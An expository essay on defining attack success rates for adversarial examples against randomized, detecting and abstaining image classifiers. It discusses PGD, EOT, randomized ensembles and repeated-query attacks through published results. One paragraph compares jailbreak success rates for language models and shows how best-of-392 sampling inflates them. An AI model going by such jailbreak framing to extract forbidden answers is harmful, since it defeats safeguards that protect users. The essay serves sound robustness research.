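# Defining attack success against classifiers that answer at random, detect attacks or abstain

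## What an attack success rate measures, and where the usual rule stops working

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers measure defenses against such alterations by robust accuracy (the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack) or by attack success rate (roughly, the share on which the attack works). Both figures need a rule for deciding when an attack has worked. The rule is simple for a classifier that always gives the same picture the same label. But some defenses add random noise before they answer, some flag suspected attacks, and some decline to answer when uncertain. For these defenses, the usual rule either doesn't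 determine whether an attack worked or gives an absurd result.

### How an attack works

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a picture x with true label y as a second picture x′ that is close to x but that the classifier gives a label other than y. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose beforehand. A norm measures the distance between x and x′, and the perturbation budget ε caps it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance over all pixel values. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, is L∞ with ε = 8/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

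In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights, so they can compute gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard gradient attack. It starts at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of a loss that grows as the classifier goes wrong. It then moves the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back inside the budget if it has left, and repeats. If the classifier has random parts, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation.

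An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, and its success depends heavily on who designs it. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they took from leading conferences, even though the inventors of almost all of them had included their own adaptive evaluations.

### Robust error for a deterministic classifier

The rule itself fits on a line. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls the quantity robust risk; robust error is the same thing:

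robust error = average over test inputs (x, y) of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

Here f is the classifier, and 1{…} is the 0-1 error, which equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The maximum makes this a worst-case measure, so a picture scores 1 if even one permitted alteration fools the classifier. Leaving the picture unaltered is also permitted, so a picture that the classifier already gets wrong scores 1 too. Robust accuracy is one minus the average score across pictures.

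Nobody computes that maximum exactly for a network of useful size. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, note that for the usual norms the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks, often AutoAttack, a fixed set of four, and count the pictures the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which relies on AutoAttack, notes that a stronger, undiscovered attack could lower the figure.

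### The denominator

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test pictures correctly before any attack, and an attack makes it mislabel 600 of those 800. Its robust accuracy is then 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Suppose the attack also changes the label on 100 of the 200 pictures that were wrong from the start, from one wrong label to another. What is the attack success rate?

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, divide the number of newly misclassified pictures by the 800 that were classified correctly before the attack, which gives 75%. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), on a framework for testing neural networks, divides the number of pictures misclassified after the attack by the number in the whole set, which gives 80%. Djilani and colleagues count a success whenever the label differs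 from the label before the attack, so they would report 70%. A reader who counts only newly misclassified pictures, as a share of the whole test set, gets 60%.

A definition does not always make clear which of these its users computed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) defines the rate as the number of successfully perturbed pictures divided by the number of all pictures, and reports 100% for AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network with 87% clean accuracy. The attack could not have caused new errors on more than 87% of a representative sample, so either pictures the network already misclassified counted as successes or the sample excluded them.

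With the 800 as denominator, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2), as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state. Robust accuracy and attack success rate can still rank defenses in opposite orders. If attacks reduce one classifier's accuracy from 95% to 57% and another's from 70% to 49%, their success rates are 40% and 30%. The second classifier looks better by attack success rate and worse by robust accuracy. Djilani and colleagues prefer a success rate because robust accuracy rises and falls with clean accuracy. That is a fair reason when the attack is the object of study, but someone choosing which classifier to deploy will care more about robust accuracy, which can be calculated from a success rate only if the clean accuracy is also reported.

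### Three premises, and how to break them

This way of counting success assumes that each input has one output, that every output is a label, and that a failed attempt carries no penalty for the attacker. The last assumption is easy to miss because it is implicit in the maximum, which keeps only the best alteration, however many the attacker tried. It is reasonable for a deterministic classifier in the white-box setting, because the attacker can search on a private copy and submit only the picture that works.

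Suppose a classifier adds fresh noise each time it answers, and mislabels a certain altered picture in 30% of draws. The 0-1 error on that picture is then random. If one draw decides, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. If the most frequent answer over many draws decides, it fails. If the attacker may submit the same picture ten times and needs only one wrong answer, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, about 97%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) writes the classifier as f(x; r), where r is the random draw, so that each picture x has a probability of a correct answer. For a deterministic classifier that probability is 0 or 1, so submitting the same picture again gives the same result.

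Randomness also affects the denominator, because whether a picture counts as "classified correctly before the attack" now depends on the draw used for the check. Counting changed labels as successes is even worse. Suppose a classifier gives a clean picture the right label in 90% of draws and one particular wrong label in the other 10%. Two draws on the untouched picture disagree 18% of the time, so an attack that does nothing has a success rate of 18%.

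Language models usually sample their answers at random, which has already led to a bad comparison of this kind. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for one method of getting forbidden answers out of a model and 0.31 for a rival method. The two rates measure different things, because the first method had 392 sampled responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, and the second had only one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each draw has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 draws.

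The formula above assumes that every output is a label, which is no longer true when a detector can reject inputs. Suppose an attack makes the underlying classifier mislabel 100 pictures out of 100, and the detector rejects 95 of them. The rejection symbol ⊥ is not equal to y, so the formula scores all 100 as errors, and would do so even if the detector had rejected every one. Lorenz and colleagues therefore report a second rate that counts only undetected attacks. With a simple detector that reads the classifier's internal feature maps, AutoAttack's success on CIFAR-10 falls from 100% to 0.33%, while the success of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest alteration that causes an error, falls only from 100% to 47%. These attacks target the classifier alone and don't try to evade the detector, so we can infer little from the low figure about an adaptive attacker. The second rate also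 doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that rejected every picture would bring it to zero.

It can also be unclear whether an attack on a classifier that abstains has succeeded. A classifier that sorts X-rays might pass any that it is less than 90% sure of to a radiologist. An alteration that lowers its confidence from 97% to 60%, without changing the most likely label, causes no wrong diagnosis but makes work for the radiologist. Someone who can alter every X-ray in this way has in effect switched the system off. The formula counts such an alteration as a success, but a rule that counts only wrong labels does not. Some defenses raise all these difficulties together. Lucas and colleagues describe one, randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture and may abstain if no label wins clearly enough.

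### Four outcomes for an attacked input

When a classifier can reject inputs, "right" and "wrong" are not enough to describe its results. In *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) sort results by whether the system accepts or rejects the input and whether the underlying label is right or wrong. They developed this scheme for ordinary inputs, but it also applies to attacked ones. The following example uses invented counts for 1,000 attacked pictures.

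| | Underlying label right | Underlying label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 500 | 100 |
| Rejected | 150 | 250 |

The accepted row is uncontroversial, with 500 failures for the attacker and 100 successes. The defense's score depends on how the 400 rejections are counted. It handled 50% of the pictures acceptably if they all count against it, and 90% if they all count in its favour. Under Condessa and colleagues' measure of classification quality, a rejection counts in the defense's favour only if the label would have been wrong, which gives 75%. Their nonrejected accuracy leaves out rejections and gives 500 out of 600, or 83%.

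Another ratio is common in work on detectors. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep a classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, to reject the classifier's dubious predictions. Their bypass rate is the share of attacks that get past the verifier among those that have already fooled the classifier. In the table that is 100 out of 350, or 29%. On CIFAR-10 they report 57% for PGD and 96% for an L2 attack that the verifier had not met in training. These figures describe the verifier, so calculating robust accuracy would also require the share of pictures on which the attack fools the classifier and the share of clean pictures that the verifier rejects.

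The lower row of the table assumes that the classifier still predicts a label for each input it rejects. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish systems whose rejector is a separate filter, systems whose rejector examines the predictor's output, and single models in which rejection is one of the possible outputs. A model of the last kind may have no label for a rejected input, in which case the 150 and the 250 would merge into one cell.

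### Flagging an attack and abstaining out of doubt

Rejection can mean two things. A detector flags an input because it looks like an attack, while an abstaining classifier withholds a label because it is too likely to be wrong, whatever the cause. Hendrickx and colleagues make a related distinction between ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right answer (for instance, because two classes overlap), and novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. They list adversarial examples under novelty rejection. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses the same two categories.

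Adversarial examples fit a little awkwardly under novelty. By construction they lie within ε of a genuine picture, so their pixels are hardly novel, and a detector has to look for something unusual elsewhere, such as in the frequency spectrum or the network's internal activations. Some detectors only threshold the classifier's own confidence, which is also how the X-ray classifier abstains, so the mechanism does not always show whether a system is detecting an attack or abstaining.

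Detectors and abstaining classifiers differ in what makes a rejection correct. A detector is right to reject an input that was attacked, while an abstaining classifier is right to reject one it would have mislabelled. If the classifier would have labelled an attacked picture correctly anyway, flagging it is correct but abstaining on it is unnecessary. Rejecting a clean picture that the classifier would have mislabelled is a false alarm for a detector but correct for an abstaining classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set their thresholds so that about 5% of clean pictures trigger a rejection, whether or not the classifier had labelled them correctly. Scoring the same system as an abstaining classifier would count some of those false positives as correct rejections.

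### What a rule has to settle

How often an attack must work depends on whether the attacker can repeat it. A 30% chance per draw is plenty for an attacker who can keep trying until one forbidden picture gets through a filter, but it is too unreliable for an attacker who has only one attempt.

An attack success rate depends on whether a rejection counts for the attacker or the defender. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) gives an explicit rule for a different setting, a stream of examples into which an adversary inserts extra ones. A wrong label always counts as an error, but abstaining counts as an error only on an ordinary example, even though the learner never finds out which examples were injected. Tramèr's robust error with detection has the same asymmetry for perturbed images. This rule suits cases in which the attacker supplies the input and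 nobody else needs an answer, such as a forbidden upload. It is much less suitable for a defaced road sign, because the driver still needs to know what the sign says.

Failed attempts can also set an attacker back. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who can query the classifier easily and without risk, and who resubmits the same input until it works. If an account locks after three failures, the picture with a 30% chance per draw gets through 66% of the time; without a lock, it gets through eventually. A rejection that triggers an investigation may set the attacker back even more, in which case an attack with many near misses is worse than its best attempt suggests.

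## Success on one draw, on average, by vote or almost always

A classifier can be random in several ways. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, analyse three of them together. A randomized ensemble holds a few trained networks and picks one for each input, weight noise disturbs the parameters of a single network, and input noise disturbs the picture before the network processes it. All three fit the notation f(x; r), where r is the number of the chosen network or the noise added on that run. For an altered picture x′ with true label y, the error probability is

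p(x′) = probability over r that f(x′; r) ≠ y

An ensemble that uses network A 70% of the time and network B 30% of the time has an error probability of 0.3 on a picture that fools only B. An evaluator can calculate this exactly by running both networks once and adding up the selection probabilities of those that misclassify the picture. When a classifier uses random noise instead, there are usually too many possible draws to do this, so the evaluator has to estimate the error probability from a sample.

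### Four criteria for the same altered picture

Under the single-draw criterion, the evaluator runs the classifier once on x′ and counts a success if the label is wrong. This matches how a gate works if it photographs each person once, runs the classifier once and acts on the answer. The result for any one picture depends partly on chance.

Averaging takes the luck out. Each test picture scores the highest error probability that the attacker can reach within the budget, and the mean of those scores is what Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call adversarial risk:

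adversarial risk = average over test inputs (x, y) of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of p(x′) ]

The expected single-draw score is one minus this risk. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues interpret it as long-term average performance, which suits a platform that sorts millions of pictures and loses about the same amount on each mistake. For a deterministic classifier, the risk reduces to ordinary robust error.

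Under the vote criterion, an attack succeeds if the label with the highest probability over draws is not y. This criterion fits a system that runs many draws and returns the most common answer, as randomized smoothing does. It does not measure attack success against a system that answers from one draw.

Finally, an evaluator can require the attack to work almost always, meaning that p(x′) ≥ 1 − δ for some small δ such as 0.1. This criterion suits an attacker who has only one attempt and must succeed. It also suits a researcher who wants to show that a defense has collapsed, because nobody can then attribute the result to a lucky draw. But it greatly overstates how safe a defense is, since with δ = 0.1, a picture that the classifier mislabels in 89% of draws counts as robust.

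In this example, the attacker has already found the best altered version of each of ten images. The classifier's error probability is 0 on four of these versions, 0.1 on three, 0.6 on two and 1 on one.

| Images | Error probability | Expected errors on one draw | Errors by vote | Errors if 90% is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0 |
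| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust accuracy | | 75% | 70% | 90% |

The 75% is an expected value. A single run through the ten images could score from 40% to 90%, depending on how the five uncertain images fall. Voting helps the defense on the three images with an error probability of 0.1, but it hurts more on the two with an error probability of 0.6. If those two had an error probability of 0.4 instead, the expected single-draw score would rise only to 79%, while the vote score would rise to 90%.

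A published average doesn't determine the vote score. Every image that the defense loses by vote has an error probability of at least one half, so the vote error is at most twice the average error. With an average accuracy of 75%, the vote score could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. By the same reasoning, if an attack succeeds only when the defense errs at least 90% of the time, the score could be anywhere from 72% to 100%.

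The vote column also assumes that, for each of the two images at 0.6, most of the wrong answers are the same label. With more than two classes, they may not be. Suppose one altered picture gets the right label in 40% of draws and three different wrong labels in 20% each, while another gets the right label in 45% and "truck" in 55%. The first has the higher error probability (0.6 against 0.55), but the vote still returns the right label for it and returns "truck" for the second. The first is therefore better for an attacker who wants a high average error, and the second for one who has to beat a vote. An evaluator who optimizes an attack for the average and then reports a vote score may overstate the strength of the defense.

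### Whether the attacker knows the draw

In the formula for adversarial risk, the maximum stands outside the average over draws. The attacker picks one x′, and only then does the classifier draw r. Swapping the two gives a different quantity:

draw hidden: max over x′ of [ average over r of 1{f(x′; r) ≠ y} ]

draw seen: average over r of [ max over x′ of 1{f(x′; r) ≠ y} ]

Suppose a defender draws one of two classifiers, A and B, with equal probability. Changing the picture in one direction fools only A, changing it in the opposite direction fools only B, and no single change fools both. If the attacker must commit before the draw, either change works half the time, so the average error is 50%. An attacker who knows which classifier will answer can choose the matching change and succeed every time, so the average error is 100%. Seeing the draw can never hurt the attacker, so the average error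 when the attacker sees it is always at least as large as when the attacker must commit beforehand.

*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) uses the term "oblivious adversary" for an attacker who knows the algorithm and the distribution of its random seeds but not the outcome. It gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where such an opponent beats anyone who always plays rock. Work on image defenses mostly makes the same assumption. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lets a white-box attacker know the distribution of the randomness but not the values drawn when the classifier answers.

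This is reasonable as long as the draw is fresh and secret. If a system starts its random number generator from a fixed seed, or draws its noise once and reuses it all day, the attacker may know the draw before attacking, and the hidden-draw score would then be the wrong one to report. A defender can also remove the secret by making the classifier deterministic. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for replacing classifiers that add noise to the input with deterministic ones that perform similarly.

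An attacker gains nothing by randomizing against a classifier whose probabilities are already fixed, because a random mixture of altered pictures can't have a higher average error than the most effective picture in the mixture. Randomizing matters only if the defender can respond. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example on the real line with two classifiers, where the attacker may move each point by at most 1. Either classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 100%, and choosing between them at random lowers it to 75%. If the attacker always moves the points at 0 to the right, a defender who learns this can switch to the classifier that resists that move and lower the risk to 50%. If the attacker picks the direction at random, the defender can't lower the risk below 75%.

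### Expectation over transformation

A gradient from one run shows how to fool a random classifier on that run only, which is why attackers average over many runs with expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it for a physical problem, adversarial pictures that stopped working when the camera angle changed. Against a randomized defense, the defense's own random step takes the place of the change in viewpoint. The attack goes as follows:

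1. Start from a picture within the budget, as in PGD.
2. Make k fresh draws r₁, …, r_k.
3. Run the classifier on the current picture with each draw, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
4. Average the k gradients. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, this estimates the gradient of the expected loss.
5. Take a PGD step in that direction and return to step 2.

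Step 2 uses fresh draws because an attack optimized against a fixed set of draws can overfit to it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed a defense for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that resizes each picture at random to between 299 and 330 pixels a side and pads it at random to 331, giving 12,528 possible patterns. The strongest attack in the original evaluation optimized against a small fixed set of these patterns and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy on images it had previously got right. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set. The defense's inventors had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible, but EOT needs only a sample of patterns at each step.

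EOT is meant for the average criterion, but it maximizes the average loss as a proxy for the average error. Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely draws. On one altered picture, the network gives the true label a probability of 0.45 on both draws, so it is wrong every time. On another, it gives the true label 0.9 on one draw and 0.05 on the other, so it is wrong half the time. The usual loss, minus the natural logarithm of the true label's probability, averages 0.80 on the first picture and 1.55 on the second. An attack that maximizes the loss will therefore choose the second picture, even though it fools the network half as often.

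Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to the resizing defense and to stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero on each run. The original tests of the pruning defense used a single gradient step. EOT with ten draws per step reduced the pruning defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

They then scored both defenses by a rule much harder on the attacker, which counted an attack only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. At ε = 0.031, the pruning defense still had less than 10% accuracy. The resizing defense's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, and every attack produced the wrong label that the attackers had chosen in advance.

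Requiring ten successes out of ten is a rough test of whether an attack almost always works. A picture with an error probability of 0.99 passes it about 90% of the time, one with 0.9 about 35% of the time, and one with 0.6 hardly ever. The rule was a good choice for a paper that set out to break defenses, because it favours the defense so strongly that averaging or voting won't rescue one that scores 0.0% under it. It would be a poor rule for advertising a defense. Even with pruning, where the attack was extremely effective, it allows a score of up to 10% where the other count gives 0%.

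### Randomized ensembles and a disputed gain

A randomized ensemble is the best test of the average criterion, because its error probability can be computed exactly and sampling error can't explain a disagreement. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proposed one on game-theoretic grounds in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They consider an attacker who incurs a small penalty for altering pictures, and prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. The mixture pairs a classifier with another that resists the attacks on it. It is open to attacks on either, but each attack works only part of the time.

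Their training method, Boosted Adversarial Training, follows this recipe. It trains one network by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), generates adversarial examples against that network, and trains a second network on them. The mixture uses the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. Pinot and colleagues report expected accuracy, computed from the exact weights, so their criterion is clear. On CIFAR-10 the mixture reached 55% under a PGD attack on the expected loss, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.8 it reached 53%, against 35%. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

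Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, repeated the experiment and at first got the same result. Under the same kind of PGD attack at ε = 8/255, a single ResNet-20, a small network, scored 45.66% and the ensemble 61.10%. They then argued that the gain of about 15 points came from a flaw in the attack.

They prove their argument for linear classifiers, where it is easiest to follow. Suppose one network's decision boundary is 0.8 north of a point, another's is 0.8 east, and an attacker can move the point by a distance of 1. Moving it north fools one network, so with equal weights the ensemble errs half the time. But the averaged gradient points north-east, and a move of length 1 in that direction goes only about 0.71 north and 0.71 east. It crosses neither boundary, so the evaluator records the point as perfectly robust.

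The paper's own attack, ARC, checks the actual error as it goes. In each round it takes the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. It approximates each network's decision boundaries by straight ones, finds the nearest, moves the current alteration in the direction that crosses that boundary, and rescales it to stay within the budget. It keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't go up. The ResNet-20 ensemble's accuracy fell from 61.10% to 40.71% under ARC, below the single network's 45.66% under PGD.

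More restarts did not help PGD find the weakness that ARC found. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave PGD ten random restarts, the ensemble's measured accuracy rose slightly, to 62.95%, even though restarts can only increase the expected loss. One would expect this if the loss were the wrong target. The pattern held across five architectures and four datasets. On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, the single network's accuracy was 24.33%, while the ensemble's was 35.92% under PGD and 19.54% under ARC.

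Simple arithmetic would have revealed the problem without a new attack. The best weight for the robust network in their experiments was about 0.9. An attacker who targets only that network reduces its accuracy to 45.66%. Even if the other network then classifies every picture correctly, the ensemble's expected accuracy is at most 0.9 × 45.66% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 51%. The PGD attack on the whole ensemble left accuracy at 61.10%, ten points worse for the attacker than targeting the robust network alone. The figures of Pinot and colleagues have the same problem on a smaller scale. They reported 55%, but the ceiling was about 54% if their first network was as robust as the 42% baseline.

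I find the comparison with the single network slightly less clean, because it pits ARC on the ensemble against PGD on the single network.

But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the weights, and under ARC the ensemble always did best when the robust network had all the weight, which reduced the ensemble to a single network. Both attacks were scored by expected accuracy with a hidden draw, so the 20-point difference came entirely from their different objectives.

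Networks that look diverse can still be fooled by the same alteration. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained by another method, DVERGE, to have different weaknesses. Each withstood about 87% of the alterations designed for the others. An ensemble that chose among the three at random with equal probability scored 43.36% under PGD but only 14.88% under ARC, which could usually find an alteration that worked on several of them.

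### When choosing at random does help

These failures don't show that randomizing is useless. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact account of what a mixture gains over its members:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − expected matching penny gap

The gap is named after the game of matching pennies. For a given picture, it is the total weight of the networks that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest total weight of networks that a single alteration can fool at once. In the example above with two opposite moves, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If one alteration fools every vulnerable network, the gap is zero and the mixture is only as good as its average member. To beat its best member, a mixture needs an expected gap larger than the difference between its members' average risk and their lowest risk.

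*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives a simpler form of the condition for two networks with adversarial risks η₁ and η₂. Randomizing helps if and only if the difference between η₁ and η₂ is less than q, the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool either network but not both at once. The best weights are then one half each, and the risk is (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2. With risks of 50% and 54% and q = 10%, the mixture has a risk of 47%, three points below that of the better network.

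This explains what went wrong with Boosted Adversarial Training. Its second network has no robustness of its own, so η₂ is 100%, and q would have to be enormous to compensate. Even in the most favourable case, the mixture's risk could not fall below 50%, so an accuracy of 61.10% was impossible at any weights. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also could not be the unique best choice, although the earlier experiments had suggested they were.

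Dbouk and Shanbhag used the theory to design a better method, BARRE, which trains each new network on attacks against the whole ensemble, itself included. With five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, it reached 47.35% under ARC, against 41.99% for one adversarially trained network under the same attack. Five networks trained separately from different starting points reached 45.77%, so most of the gain came from choosing at random among networks of similar strength. On this evidence the gain is real, but about a third of the one first reported for randomized ensembles. BARRE's practical advantage may be that it needs less computation. With four networks, it roughly matched a deterministic ensemble (46.44% against 46.34%) using a quarter of the computation, because only one network runs per input.

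Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two classes, leaving aside how much computation it takes, for every random classifier there is a deterministic one with an adversarial risk at least as low. The deterministic classifier answers "class 1" whenever the random classifier's probability of that answer exceeds some threshold. The random classifier's risk equals the average risk of these threshold classifiers over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so at least one of them is no worse than the average. The best threshold need not be one half, so a majority vote is not always the right replacement.

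The argument fails with three or more classes. Suppose an attacker has pictures of a cat, a dog and a truck, and can alter any two of them into the same ambiguous picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to choose one label for each of the three ambiguous pictures, and each choice lets the attacker succeed on one of the originals. At most one original can have its correct label chosen for both of its ambiguous pictures, so robust accuracy is at most 33%. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels has an error probability of one half on every original, and so an expected accuracy of 50% under attack. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies such problems using graph theory, and concludes that randomization can play a crucial role when there are more than two classes.

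But that advantage exists only when success is averaged over draws and the attacker can't see the draw. If the attacker sees the result of the coin toss before choosing an attack, the classifier is effectively deterministic, and its accuracy is again at most 33%. Taking a vote also makes it deterministic, with the same limit. If an attack must work 90% of the time to count, the classifier's accuracy is 100%. If the attacker can keep resubmitting the picture, the attack will eventually succeed on all three.

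## Repeated attempts: when one wrong answer is enough

Someone who wants to post a forbidden picture needs the filter to fail only once. If the filter adds new random noise to every upload, a picture it blocked this morning may get through this afternoon. The any-of-k score measures robustness against this kind of attacker by counting an attack as successful if the classifier mislabels the altered picture in at least one of k runs.

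If the draws are independent, a classifier with error probability p gives the right label k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The score is therefore

any-of-k score = average over test inputs (x, y) of [ min over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of (1 − p(x′))^k ]

The altered picture with the highest error probability is the attacker's best choice for every k, so an evaluator who has already found that picture for the average criterion doesn't need a new attack. For the ten images scored earlier by average, vote and near-certainty, the expected number that survive is as follows.

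| Images | Error probability | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.19 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-of-k score | | 75% | 63% | 50.5% | 40% |

Voting and the nine-in-ten rule both treat the three images with an error probability of 0.1 as safe, but an attacker who keeps retrying those images will eventually get a wrong answer.

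A published average is little help in predicting how fast the score falls. If the average accuracy is 75%, the any-of-10 score can be anywhere from 5.6%, if the classifier errs in a quarter of draws on every picture, to 75%, if it always errs on a quarter of the pictures and never on the rest.

The score also depends on the choice of k. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so nearly every picture, altered or not, has some tiny chance of a wrong label. With no limit on k, any classifier that adds such noise would therefore score close to zero. If the error probability is one in a thousand, the attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of success, and whether that is a serious weakness depends on whether anyone can make that many.

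### The case against fresh randomness

Lucas and colleagues call this effect the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in, and use it to argue against randomized defenses. The argument holds only if queries are easy and safe to make, as mentioned earlier, a single error brings a large reward, and each query uses fresh randomness. The attacker just resubmits a finished picture and so needs to see only the label.

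They compare the random classifier with a copy that uses one fixed draw d for every query. Let c(x) = 1 − p(x) be the probability that the random classifier labels x correctly, and let q(x) be 1 if the fixed copy labels x correctly and 0 otherwise. The paper states that c(x)^k ≤ q(x) for each picture, which is too strong. If the random classifier is right in 90% of draws and d happens to be one of the other 10%, q(x) is 0, while the random classifier still has a 35% chance of surviving ten attempts. The inequality does hold between averages:

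average of c(x)^k ≤ average of c(x) = average of q(x)

Each average is over the test pictures, and the last is also over the choice of d. The first step holds because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power can't increase it. The second holds because a draw fixed in advance is still a random draw. A particular d can score below the average by chance.

The inequality also treats the altered pictures as fixed. An attacker who knows d can tailor a picture to it, which they can't do against fresh noise. In the earlier example, no single change fools both classifier A and classifier B. A defender who always uses A loses every time to an attacker who knows this. A defender who picks A or B with equal probability for each query loses 50% of the time if the attacker has one attempt, 75% with two and 97% with five. Randomizing helps here for any finite number of attempts, but with five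 the benefit is hardly worth having.

Lucas and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect randomized smoothing. They ran the underlying network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the results into groups of n, and took the most common label in each group as one answer from the defense. From these answers they estimated each image's error probability and calculated how accuracy falls with repeated attempts. A fixed version of the defense uses the same n noise patterns every time, so repetition doesn't lower its accuracy. The random version did worse than the fixed one at every n they tried, including 100, the number in the original defense. They describe adding noise to the original test images, without first altering them adversarially, so the experiment seems to isolate the effect of repetition on images that were already borderline.

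An attacker can still get a wrong answer from a vote over about 100 noisy copies of a picture by submitting the picture repeatedly. Suppose there are two classes and the network mislabels a single noisy copy of some picture 40% of the time. A vote over 101 copies then returns the wrong label only about 2% of the time, but an attacker who submits the picture 100 times has an 88% chance of at least one wrong answer. Voting increases the number of attempts an attacker is likely to need, but it fully protects a picture only if the network never mislabels a noisy copy of it or the vote is so large that no attacker would keep trying long enough to succeed.

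### Fresh noise against fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness doesn't make each attempt much harder. If it did, the Nag Factor would matter less. They made deterministic versions of three defenses by resetting the random seed before each answer, then attacked these and the randomized originals with PGD. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies. The two versions were also nearly as robust as each other for a defense that adds noise and then uses an energy-based model (a network that scores how typical a picture is) to make the picture more typical.

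Before a picture is classified, the purification defense DiffPure adds noise to it and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed seed, 83% with two seeds used alternately, and 88% with three seeds in rotation, the same as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues point out that DiffPure keeps 76% of its original robustness with the fixed seed, and conclude that most of the protection comes from the deterministic denoising.

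This supports the limited claim that much of the robustness this attack measured remains when the noise is fixed. It doesn't support the paper's general statement that deterministic versions have similar or equal robustness, because robustness dropped by 21 points. The recovery with three seeds is also suspicious. An attacker who knows the three noise patterns can tailor a picture to one of them and submit it three times in a row, which guarantees that the pattern comes up. If each seed is as weak as the one tested, this would work on about a third of the pictures, and the any-of-3 score could be no higher than about 67%. The 88% score is therefore probably due more to the attack's difficulty with changing noise than to the classifier's robustness.

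Other tests suggest that the 88% was too high from the start. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured DiffPure's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures at 89%, so an attack that leaves 88% has barely worked. They found that accuracy fell to 69% under 20 steps of PGD, and to 56% when the attack averaged ten draws at each step.

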